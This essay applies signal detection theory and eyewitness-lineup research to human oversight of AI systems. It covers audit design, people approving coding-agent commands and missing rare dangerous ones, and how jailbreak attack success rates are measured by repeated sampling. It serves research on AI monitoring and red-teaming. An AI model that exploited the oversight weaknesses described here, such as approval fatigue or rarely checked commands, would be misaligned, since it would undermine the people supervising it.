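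In the second experiment, with 1,003 people, Colloff and Wixted replaced the innocent suspect and one filler. The extra faces now raised the part of the ROC curve that comes from "yes" answers. The improvement was smaller when "no" answers were included. The area under the full curve was 0.83 with the extra faces and 0.80 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people who said "no" remembered the culprit less well to begin with, or used the confidence scale less consistently.

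A third experiment, with 1,642 people, used innocent suspects and fillers drawn at random from a large pool and added an ordinary simultaneous lineup. The curves for "yes" answers were about equally high for the simultaneous showup and the lineup, and both were above the standard showup's. This is good evidence that comparison can help without siphoning. The discrimination estimates from a signal detection model fit this explanation less well. They were 1.56 for the simultaneous showup, 1.25 for the lineup and 1.23 for the standard showup, so in the model almost none of the lineup's advantage over the standard showup comes from better discrimination.

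The red border also made witnesses more willing to accuse. They identified both guilty and innocent suspects more often than witnesses who saw the ordinary lineup.

### Equal memory can produce unequal curves

If comparison improves discrimination, witnesses should also discriminate better in simultaneous lineups than in sequential ones. Kaesler and colleagues tested this with a separate model for each procedure. As in the table above, the witness picks the best match above the criterion in a simultaneous lineup and the first match above it in a sequential lineup. They applied the models to 22 older studies, their own new experiment and eight more recent studies.

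| Data | Participants | Discriminability, simultaneous | Discriminability, sequential | Criterion, simultaneous | Criterion, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies | 3,871 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 1.61 |
| New experiment | 589 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Recent studies | 6,453 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

None of the differences in discriminability was statistically significant. Averaged over all 10,913 participants, the simultaneous lineup had an advantage of 0.09, close to zero. Witnesses used a clearly stricter criterion in sequential lineups in the first two analyses but not in the third.

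These results are consistent with the higher ROC curves for simultaneous lineups, because a lineup's rules affect its curve too. In the table of expected results, the same witness with the same criterion identifies 43% of culprits in a simultaneous lineup and 33% in a sequential one, with a false-alarm rate of 15% in both. The sequential witness reaches the suspect only if every earlier face fell below the criterion. Averaged over the suspect's six possible positions, that happens 48% of the time, which reduces the showup's hit rate from 69% to 33% and its false-alarm rate from 31% to 15%. If the sequential witness adopts a stricter criterion of 1.0, the ratio of hits to false alarms rises to 3.2, above the simultaneous lineup's 2.9. This reproduces the pattern that once seemed to favor sequential lineups, even though the witness's memory is the same.

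Wixted and Mickes (2018) distinguish theoretical discriminability, which is how much guilty and innocent suspects overlap in a witness's memory, from empirical discriminability, which is how well the witness sorts suspects into guilty and innocent. They argue that psychologists testing a theory of memory need the first and police choosing a procedure need the second. A procedure that makes witnesses stop before they reach the culprit is worse for the police, whatever the reason. Similarly, a company choosing an AI review process should care how many bad outputs its reviewers catch at a given number of false alarms, while a researcher asking whether comparison sharpens judgment needs a model of how reviewers decide in each format.

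Kaesler and colleagues also suggest why their results might not show a real benefit from comparison. A simultaneous lineup lets witnesses discount shared features, but it also makes them consider six candidates at once. Kaesler's team regards Colloff and Wixted's experiment as a cleaner test because witnesses in both of its showups make one decision about one face.

### Later models

Kellen and McAdoo, building on work by Rotello and Chen and by Wilson and colleagues, explain that a single ROC curve can seriously misrepresent a sequential lineup. As witnesses become more lenient, they say "yes" to earlier faces, so they see the culprit less often. If the witness in the table lowers the criterion from 0.5 to −0.5, the hit rate falls from 33% to 22% while the false-alarm rate rises to 17%. This makes the curve bend back on itself, so researchers need to analyze each position in the sequence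 separately.

Diagnostic feature detection predicts that witnesses will discriminate better later in the sequence, after they have seen which features are common. Wilson and colleagues found such an improvement after the first face. Kellen and McAdoo caution that this finding may depend on the model's assumptions about the criterion. A witness who has just rejected a face that looked a lot like the culprit may raise the criterion for the next one. In their illustration, the criterion rises from 0.65 to 0.81 after the witness rejects the culprit, but only to 0.69 after the witness rejects an innocent person.

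Researchers also disagree about how witnesses combine the evidence from several faces. *Models of lineup memory* found that an "ensemble" model fit best. In this model, witnesses judge how far a face stands out from the rest of the group, and features shared by all the faces improve discrimination. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022) found evidence against this model in *Disentangling Different Aspects of Between-Item Similarity Unveils Evidence Against the Ensemble Model*. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) argue in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* that earlier models reduce the whole lineup to one dimension. Their model keeps a separate signal for each person, so it can represent how closely the suspect resembles particular fillers. The experiments with marked suspects still support a benefit from comparison, but researchers haven't settled how it works.

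### How similar the fillers should be

Lineup fillers who look nothing like the culprit make any suspect stand out, including an innocent one. But if fillers look almost exactly like the suspect, a guilty suspect is harder to identify, because the fillers share the features that would have distinguished the culprit. According to diagnostic feature detection theory, the best fillers match the witness's description but otherwise differ from the suspect as much as possible.

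The experiments support only part of this. *Lineup fairness* (2019) found that discrimination declined when the fillers were extremely similar to the suspect and that accuracy generally improved when more features varied. The people in that experiment's most uniform lineups were more alike than they would be in any real lineup.

Matching fillers to a description is also hard. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (2022) notes that witnesses often leave out important details, and that people perceive faces largely as wholes, which are difficult to put into words.

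A registered report with the same title (2023) used measurements of faces to choose fillers at different distances from the suspect. The researchers predicted that the least similar fillers would work best. They found no significant differences, though the most similar fillers had the highest score. But they had matched the fillers to the suspect on general demographic traits instead of a description, and witnesses picked the innocent suspect more often than chance when the fillers were least similar. Those lineups may therefore have been unfair, in which case the theory doesn't predict an advantage for them.

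### Choosing clean outputs for an AI audit

An AI audit could use the simultaneous showup. A reviewer would see one marked code change beside several that experts had already verified, and decide whether to accept the marked one. The verified changes could show the reviewer what normal work from that coding agent looks like, and the tester could measure both hits and false alarms because the reviewer would still give a yes/no answer. Colloff and Wixted's third experiment suggests that the tester should watch for extra false alarms, since marking one item may make it look suspicious.

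The choice of clean outputs can make reviewers seem better at detection than they are. Suppose a tester asks a person to plant a bug in one program and takes five clean programs straight from a model. Reviewers may pick out the altered program because its comments or variable names look different, even if they don't know what the bug does. The tester can avoid this by making similar but harmless edits to the clean programs.

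A bad set of clean outputs can also hide people's skill at detection, as the look-alike suspect did in the mugging experiment. If one correct reply about ibuprofen contains an unusual but accurate dose, nurses may pick it instead of the reply with the planted error. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the nurses cannot recognize dangerous advice. Drawing the clean replies at random from a large pool, as in Colloff and Wixted's third experiment, keeps one odd reply from deciding the result.

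Testers can adapt the check that uses people who haven't seen the crime by showing each set of outputs to people who lack the knowledge or documents needed to find the error. If those people pick the target more often than chance, the set contains a giveaway. The mugging lineup passed such a check and was still unfair, so testers should also see which clean outputs qualified reviewers pick by mistake.

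Every such test also needs sets with no bad output. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.5 sees six outputs and can either pick one as bad or answer "none." If one output is bad, the reviewer picks it 43% of the time, picks a clean output 52% of the time, and answers "none" 5% of the time. If all six are clean, the reviewer still picks one 89% of the time. A forced-choice test using only sets with a bad output would give this reviewer a score of 45% and would not measure how often the reviewer makes false accusations in clean sets.

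Police scoring would give the same reviewer a much lower false-alarm rate, 15%, because the police can ignore accusations against fillers. An auditor usually can't ignore accusations against clean outputs. If all six outputs are real work whose quality nobody has verified, somebody has to spend time investigating each false accusation, and siphoning only moves the accusation from one clean output to another. The police scoring method suits an audit only when the tester has deliberately added verified outputs that can be rejected without consequences.

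How reviewers express doubt about a set also matters. In Colloff and Wixted's third experiment, a confident "no" at either kind of showup was strong evidence that the suspect was innocent, while a confident rejection of a whole lineup was much less informative. They suggest following a rejected lineup with a question about the suspect alone. Reviewers who answer "none" could likewise rate their confidence that each output is sound, which would show whether they seriously doubted the bad one.

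Lineups are an imperfect comparison because a witness has only a memory to match a face against, while an auditor judges content and can check it, for example by consulting a drug reference or running a program. A disagreement between two outputs can show the auditor what to check, so side-by-side review may help auditors more than it helps witnesses.

Side-by-side comparison may also lead reviewers to overlook errors that all the outputs share. Lineups don't have this problem, because police choose fillers so that shared features don't indicate guilt, and a witness is right to ignore them. But six replies from one chatbot may all repeat the same mistake. If all six wrongly describe ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, a nurse who looks for the reply that stands out will find nothing wrong. At least one of the comparison replies should come from a source that doesn't share the model's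 errors, such as a pharmacist.

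## How warnings and rare targets change what people catch

A witness at a lineup knows that a crime was committed and that the culprit may be among the faces, but a programmer supervising a coding agent gets no such warning. The agent requests permission for one harmless command after another, and a dangerous one may not appear for weeks, if at all.

Test designers can interpret this difference in two ways. They can see an announced test as measuring what oversight depends on, because nobody can stop a command they wouldn't recognize as dangerous. Or they can see it as measuring a skill overseers seldom get to use, because nothing in their ordinary work signals when it is needed. *As Good as a Coin Toss* takes the second view of deepfake tests.

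### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

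Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate did not change with session length. People would have added little as a second check, since they blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

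In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 39% is not a hit rate, because a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach. It does show that users don't approve everything. The 97% leaves out many commands that users no longer see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% and called the problem "approval fatigue".

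Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study while making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The testers also worked in an artificial workplace with no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. A programmer with a live customer database might read more carefully.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't tell from the 13.6% whether they were poor at recognizing danger or merely reluctant to block anything. The earlier article gives both error rates for a previous version of the classifier. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

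### Converting 13.6% into a forced-choice score

The 3% of prompts that users reject in the field can stand in for the missing false-alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78,

and the predicted accuracy in 2AFC is Φ(0.78/√2), or about 71%. The criterion *c* is 1.49, far toward approval. On these assumptions, the testers who let 86% of the dangerous commands through would pick the dangerous command from a pair about seven times in ten.

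The prediction depends heavily on the borrowed rate.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | Predicted 2AFC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 81% |
| 3% | 0.78 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 55% |

The 3% comes from different people doing different work, and some of those rejections were probably correct. The calculation also treats 1,053 people who each saw one dangerous command as if they were one judge with one criterion.

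The 71% figure also depends on everyone having read the prompt. Suppose about 14% of the testers read it and blocked the command, while the rest clicked "approve" without looking. A forced choice would make all of them read both commands, and since the dangerous one was obvious, they might score close to 100%. The 71% therefore only illustrates how far apart scores from two formats can be.

The decline during a session is just as ambiguous. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24. But if testers became more willing to approve everything, and their false-alarm rate dropped from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.93. The early and late figures also come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start.

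### Rare targets

By the fiftieth harmless prompt, a tester may be tired and has also learned that dangerous commands are rare. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity separately from fatigue, mostly in visual search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets that appeared in either 50% or 1% of images. People missed 7% of targets at the higher rate and 30% at the lower one, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

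The effect also appears with more realistic material. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) described Wolfe's experiments with X-rays of luggage, in which a typical person missed about four of 20 weapons when half the bags contained one. When the same 20 weapons were spread among 1,000 bags, the person missed eight or nine. Radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test session full of cancers, but 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. Wolfe cautioned that these cases were harder than usual.

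Even among rare items, people miss the rarest ones most often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognize, which could explain some of the gap.

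*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications that had data on both sensitivity and the criterion. It compared searches in which targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with searches in which they appeared about half the time. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

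The 1.80 is probably too high, though the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the data were missing.

A stricter criterion can be sensible when targets are rare. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, that missing it is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and that the reviewer has a d′ of 1. By the rule used for the clinic, the best criterion is 0.5 + ln(99/20) = 2.10, at which the reviewer blocks 1.8% of harmless commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones. If missing a dangerous command were 1,000 times as bad, the best criterion would be −1.81, and the reviewer would block 96% of harmless commands. No criterion lets a reviewer with a d′ of 1 catch nearly all dangerous commands while allowing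 most harmless ones.

### What people learn from feedback

The criterion shift was larger when experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Programmers seldom get such feedback, and may learn that they approved something harmful only days later, or never. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects real work.

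Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time sometimes do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. A programmer who behaved this way would start rejecting borderline commands after a long run of harmless ones. Visual search experiments have not reliably produced this pattern, and a 97% approval rate is not evidence of it.

Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which Wolfe's group tried to make people less strict by inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People became more willing to report targets and stayed so when targets were rare again. Telling people how common targets are may not have the same effect, since *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations learned from experience affect search differently from those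 learned from instructions.

### Wandering minds and long watches

Rarity may also make people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else.

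People missed more targets and made more false alarms when their minds had wandered. Mind wandering therefore seems to lower sensitivity, since a stricter criterion would have reduced false alarms. Minds wandered more often when targets were rare, at least on trials that contained a target. After the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target frequency added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

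Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering is the full explanation, because some competing statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of research point to a criterion shift. Their results are compatible with those of Caruso and colleagues, who found a small average change in sensitivity. The confidence interval for that change runs from −0.11 to 0.37, so a modest loss of sensitivity when targets are rare is still possible.

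In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours. The hand moved in regular steps, and people reported its occasional double steps. They missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Double steps were no rarer later in the watch, so rarity alone doesn't explain why people missed more after the first half hour.

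Mackworth's detection rates don't show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed. Later researchers who also counted false alarms found that observers often adopt a stricter criterion during a watch. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity also falls when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

Approving commands differs from the tasks in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a tired programmer can reread it. Programmers who miss a dangerous command probably did not read it properly or did not expect trouble when they read it.

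### Objects that people deny seeing

People busy with one task can also fail to report something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, about half the viewers counting basketball passes did not report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Researchers usually conclude that such viewers saw nothing because they answered "no" to a question like "Did you notice anything unusual?", but a cautious person may also answer "no" after a vague impression.

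*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people, who were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual and then asked about the unexpected object. In the first, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% correctly chose whether the line had been on the left or the right, a d′ of about 0.5. In a later experiment, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34.

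In three of the experiments, some participants saw no extra object, which gave a false-alarm rate for the yes/no question. In the largest of these, colored shapes moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. People reported an extra object 71% of the time when there was one and 7% of the time when there wasn't. Their d′ was 2.01, and their *c* of 0.45 indicates a clear reluctance to say "yes".

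These results show that people who answer "no" can still have some information about what they missed, but usually not much. In the experiment with moving shapes, people who denied noticing anything had a d′ of only 0.12 for the object's color and 0.23 for its shape, and could not tell which side it had been on. Nartker and colleagues found a strict criterion together with weak but real sensitivity among people who answered "no". They gave everyone a demanding task, so they did not measure how far sensitivity or the criterion moves when attention shifts.

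An announced forced-choice test would overestimate how often such people report a problem at work. It would still reveal that some of them had evidence they did not act on, which the hit rate alone would not show.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained security flaws, and told some of them to focus on security. The instruction made developers eight times as likely to find a flaw. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in that code, so the main obstacle was probably not that developers didn't know what to look for.

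The eightfold figure counts only detections, so it doesn't separate sensitivity from the criterion. The instruction may have directed reviewers to the parts of the code where flaws are likely, which would raise sensitivity. It may also have made them willing to mention doubts that free-report audits allow reviewers to keep to themselves.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to separate the two. In this experiment on AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. For example, the subtle version of an answer about the sun's color in space gave it as pale violet, and the blatant version gave it as neon green. Half the participants saw a warning with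 each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

For each kind of answer, the published results give the percentage that people classified correctly and the percentage they were unsure about. For correct answers, the remaining percentage is the false-alarm rate.

| Fabrication | Warning | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | No | 25.3% | 8.6% | 0.70 |
| Subtle | Yes | 31.8% | 8.0% | 0.93 |
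| Blatant | No | 48.4% | 8.6% | 1.32 |
| Blatant | Yes | 57.4% | 8.0% | 1.59 |

People who saw the warning caught more fabrications without rejecting more correct answers, so their sensitivity rose by about 0.25 standard deviations. The gain shrinks to about 0.1 standard deviations if "unsure" counts as a flag, because some of the improvement came from people who moved from "unsure" to "inaccurate". Both figures pool everyone's answers.

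Warnings do not always work this way. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which warnings about misinformation lowered trust in genuine news, as a shift in criterion would. Their own experiment also favored detection, because two thirds of the answers contained fabrications and each person read only 18. A warning may have much less effect when people see it beside every answer for months and nearly all the answers are right. Even in the experiment, the warning did not make people less likely to "like" or share false answers.

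### Knowing that the AI is usually right

Overseers often learn from experience or from their employer that the system is reliable, which is the opposite of a warning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with the AI and then gave a final answer. The AI's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right for three of the four questions. People's final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the AI's answer.

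The published counts are enough to estimate people's sensitivity. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of them gave the right answer, so they rejected 37.5% of the wrong answers. For overall accuracy to be 71%, they must also have rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.60 and a *c* of about 0.62, a lean toward accepting the AI's answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI itself supported the right answer during the discussion, so some of the apparent detection was luck.

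With so little sensitivity, people could hardly have been more accurate than the AI. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and d′ is 0.60, the most accurate criterion makes 75.3% of judgments correct, compared with 75% for approving everything, and catches only 6% of the wrong answers. An employer who rewards overall accuracy when errors are uncommon therefore encourages reviewers to approve nearly everything.

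Participants who first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers did better than the others when the AI's original answer was wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they found no significant improvement in overall accuracy.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the AI. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again close to the AI's 75%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues think people took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

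Participants' confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, so their research gave them some useful evidence. But it also made them more likely to accept answers in general, which is a change in criterion. The study doesn't show how much of that shift came from being told the AI was usually right, as all participants were, and how much came from seeing the AI's answer before doing the research, as everyone in the main experiment did. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without an AI answer scored 73%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

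### Separating rarity, fatigue and ignorance

Three things could explain the failures in the approval-prompt study: dangerous commands were rare, sessions were long, and the testers did not know what to look for. An experiment could separate these causes by randomly varying each one among programmers who approve a coding agent's commands.

To test how not knowing the target affects what programmers catch, the experimenters could tell half of them to watch for commands that destroy data or leak secrets, and tell the rest only that they are in a coding study. It is harder to vary how rare the dangerous commands are, because uninformed programmers who see several will soon guess the purpose of the test. The experimenters could instead vary how often programmers see commands that are wrong but harmless, such as one that creates a file in the wrong folder. These would make up one in five commands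 for one group and one in 100 for another. Every programmer would then see a single dangerous command.

To test for fatigue, that command could come after ten prompts for some people and after 100 for others, assigned at random so that quick clickers do not all end up in the late group. Half of the late group could take a break just before the command. A break relieves fatigue, but people would still expect the next prompt to be harmless. If those who took a break do as well as the early group, fatigue was the main problem. If they do no better than those in the late group who had no break, expectation is the more likely cause.

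Every session would also need safe commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a temporary folder. If informed programmers block more of the dangerous commands but no more of the safe ones, knowing the target has raised their sensitivity. If they block more of both, knowing the target may only have made them more suspicious in general. With 500 people in each of two groups, hit rates near 14% and precisely measured false-alarm rates, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in d′.

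A programmer who reads every prompt but rarely objects and one who approves without reading would both block few commands of any kind, so false alarms would not distinguish them. A surprise question right after the dangerous command could distinguish them by showing that command beside a similar one and asking which the programmer had just approved. People who had not read the command would be right half the time.

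## Choosing formats and measures for red-teaming and evaluation

Experimenters in such a study would have hit rates, false-alarm rates and perhaps ROC curves, and would have to choose a main measure to report. Eyewitness researchers have argued over this choice for more than a decade. Gary Wells and colleagues want to combine error rates with the base rate of guilty suspects, while John Wixted and Laura Mickes want to use ROC analysis.

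### What a flag means and which procedure discriminates better

Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, treat an identification as evidence that should change an investigator's estimate of whether the suspect is guilty. The size of the change depends on the diagnosticity ratio:

odds of guilt after an identification = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

Expressed as a probability, the result is the predictive value, which is the share of flagged items that really are targets.

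In *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, Wixted and Mickes reply that this calculation has no bearing on which procedure is more accurate. In the experiment they use, witnesses identified 61% of guilty suspects and 42% of innocent ones at showups, and 67% and 10% at lineups. The last two columns of the table give the predictive values for two mixtures of suspects.

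| Procedure | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value, 100 guilty and 100 innocent | Predictive value, 100 guilty and 1,000 innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showup | 61% | 42% | 59% | 13% |
| Lineup | 67% | 10% | 87% | 40% |

The lineup is better for both mixtures, and would be for any other, because it catches more guilty suspects and accuses fewer innocent ones. A police force can therefore choose the lineup without knowing the base rate, but a detective needs the base rate to judge an identification from a lineup, because the suspect is 87% likely to be guilty in one mixture and 40% likely in the other. Wixted and Mickes write that the two analyses "address different questions".

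The base rate is often unknown. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*, most experiments include the culprit in half the lineups, but the proportion in real lineups is unknown and probably varies from place to place. AI developers also seldom know what proportion of an agent's commands are dangerous, so they can report the predictive value for several plausible base rates.

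An ROC curve based only on suspect identifications also leaves out evidence. In the lineup experiment, witnesses picked a filler in about 10% of lineups that contained the culprit and 54% of those that did not, so picking a filler is evidence that the suspect is innocent. *Distinguishing Between Investigator Discriminability and Eyewitness Discriminability* uses this kind of evidence to build full ROC curves for lineups, by separating the witness's task from the investigator's. The witness decides whether the culprit is in the lineup and, if so, who it is. The investigator already knows which people are fillers, and uses the witness's answer and confidence to judge whether the suspect is the culprit. In an AI company, a reviewer and the manager who acts on the reviewer's flags have similarly different tasks, and a test can measure how well each does.

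### When one output in a hundred is bad

Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and flags 5% of the clean ones. The judge catches 26 of the bad outputs and also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so 26 of the 521 flags, or 5%, are correct. The next table gives this percentage, called the predictive value, at other base rates and for a judge with a d′ of 2. Both judges flag 5% of clean outputs.

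| Base rate | Flags that are right, d′ = 1 | Flags that are right, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 93% |
| 10% | 37% | 59% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

At a base rate of 1%, even a judge who caught all 100 bad outputs would be right in only 17% of flags, because the judge would still raise 495 false alarms. When bad outputs are this rare, a low false-alarm rate raises the predictive value of a flag more than a high hit rate does.

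A predictive value of 5% may still be acceptable. If each flag sends an output to a second reviewer, that reviewer reads 20 outputs to find one bad one. That is little work to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but a lot to catch a typing error.

### The criterion that costs least

Peh and colleagues give a general rule for weighing these costs. If f₁ and f₀ are again the heights of the target and clean curves at a given level of suspicion, the judge should flag an item when f₁/f₀ is greater than

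β* = (share of clean items / share of targets) × (V_pass + C_false alarm) / (V_hit + C_miss).

C is the cost of each kind of mistake and V is the value of each kind of correct decision. The rule adds them because a judge who wrongly flags a clean item incurs the cost of the false alarm and also loses the benefit of passing the item. For two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is

k* = d′/2 + ln(β*)/d′.

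With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 1, flagging 5% of clean outputs is the best policy if a miss is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio and the base rate stay the same, the best criterion for other judges is as follows.

| d′ | Best criterion | Targets caught | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 2% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.645 | 26% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 67% | 6% |

The judge with a d′ of 0.5 should flag almost nothing, because nearly every flag would be wrong. A company whose reviewers are this weak has to give them better evidence or replace the approval step.

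The formula uses the base rate that Wells and colleagues emphasize, and the ROC curve shows which pairs of error rates the judge can reach. When one procedure's curve lies above another's everywhere, as in Wixted and Mickes's example, the procedure with the higher curve is better whatever the base rate and costs. When the curves cross, the procedure with the larger area under its curve can be the worse choice for a given base rate and costs.

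Suppose reviewers using tool A have a d′ of 1 with two curves of equal width, so their AUC is 0.76. With tool B, the target curve is also centered on 1 but is twice as wide as the clean one, which gives an AUC of 0.67. If the workplace can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean outputs, reviewers catch 9% of the bad outputs with tool A and 25% with tool B. Tool B does better at this rate because it makes some faults obvious. A report that compares tools should therefore include the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the workplace will accept.

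### Matching the format to the purpose

| What the tester wants to know | Format | What to report | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people can see the evidence at all | Forced choice | Accuracy compared with chance | How many bad outputs people would stop at work |
| Which tool or training course helps more | Confidence ratings | ROC curves and hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate | Where reviewers will set their criterion at work |
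| How an approval step will perform | Yes/no at a realistic base rate | Both error rates and the predictive value | Whether reviewers miss faults from ignorance, caution or inattention |
| Which faults the testers have not thought of | Free report | Confirmed and false findings per document | That a document without findings is free of faults |

A high score in forced choice is good evidence that the outputs contain usable signs of misbehavior. A score near chance is weaker evidence that such signs are absent, because reviewers may have judged only one of the two outputs or looked for the wrong sign. Before concluding that a fault is invisible, the tester should ask experts about that specific fault and give them unlimited time.

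Yes/no results apply only to conditions similar to the test's. If reviewers catch 69% of faults when half the outputs are faulty, they will probably catch fewer when one in a hundred is, because people are less willing to call an output faulty when faults are rare. Ratings collected when faults are common have the same problem if the tester uses them to predict decisions at work, but the tester can still use them to compare how well two tools help reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

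Free report suits the early stages of red-teaming, when nobody has a list of likely faults. A confirmed finding proves that the fault exists. But if ten people examine a model and report nothing, the developer learns little about how common faults are unless the same people have also found the faults in models known to have them.

### What counts as a successful attack

Red-teamers go from finding faults to measuring them when they report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge rules successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

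In one example, researchers reported that their new attack on Llama 2 13B succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. The established method generated only one final response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The two percentages therefore measure different things, since the first reflects success over many attempts and the second reflects success in a single attempt.

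Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests 50 times each, without any attack method, to a related model set to give highly varied answers. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on that model under a similar rule, though with a different judge. A sophisticated attack may therefore succeed only slightly more often than repeating a plain request.

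A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently of one another, and a single flag in 392 attempts counts as success, the judge will count 98% of completely useless attacks as successful. Real mistakes are less independent, but testers who count the best of many attempts still need a judge with a very low false-alarm rate.

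Anthropic reports that the firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against a rival coding agent, and that 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. For a company worried about a persistent attacker, the more important figure is the share of scenarios in which an attack worked at least once. That share could be anywhere from 7% to 58%, because the 42 successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

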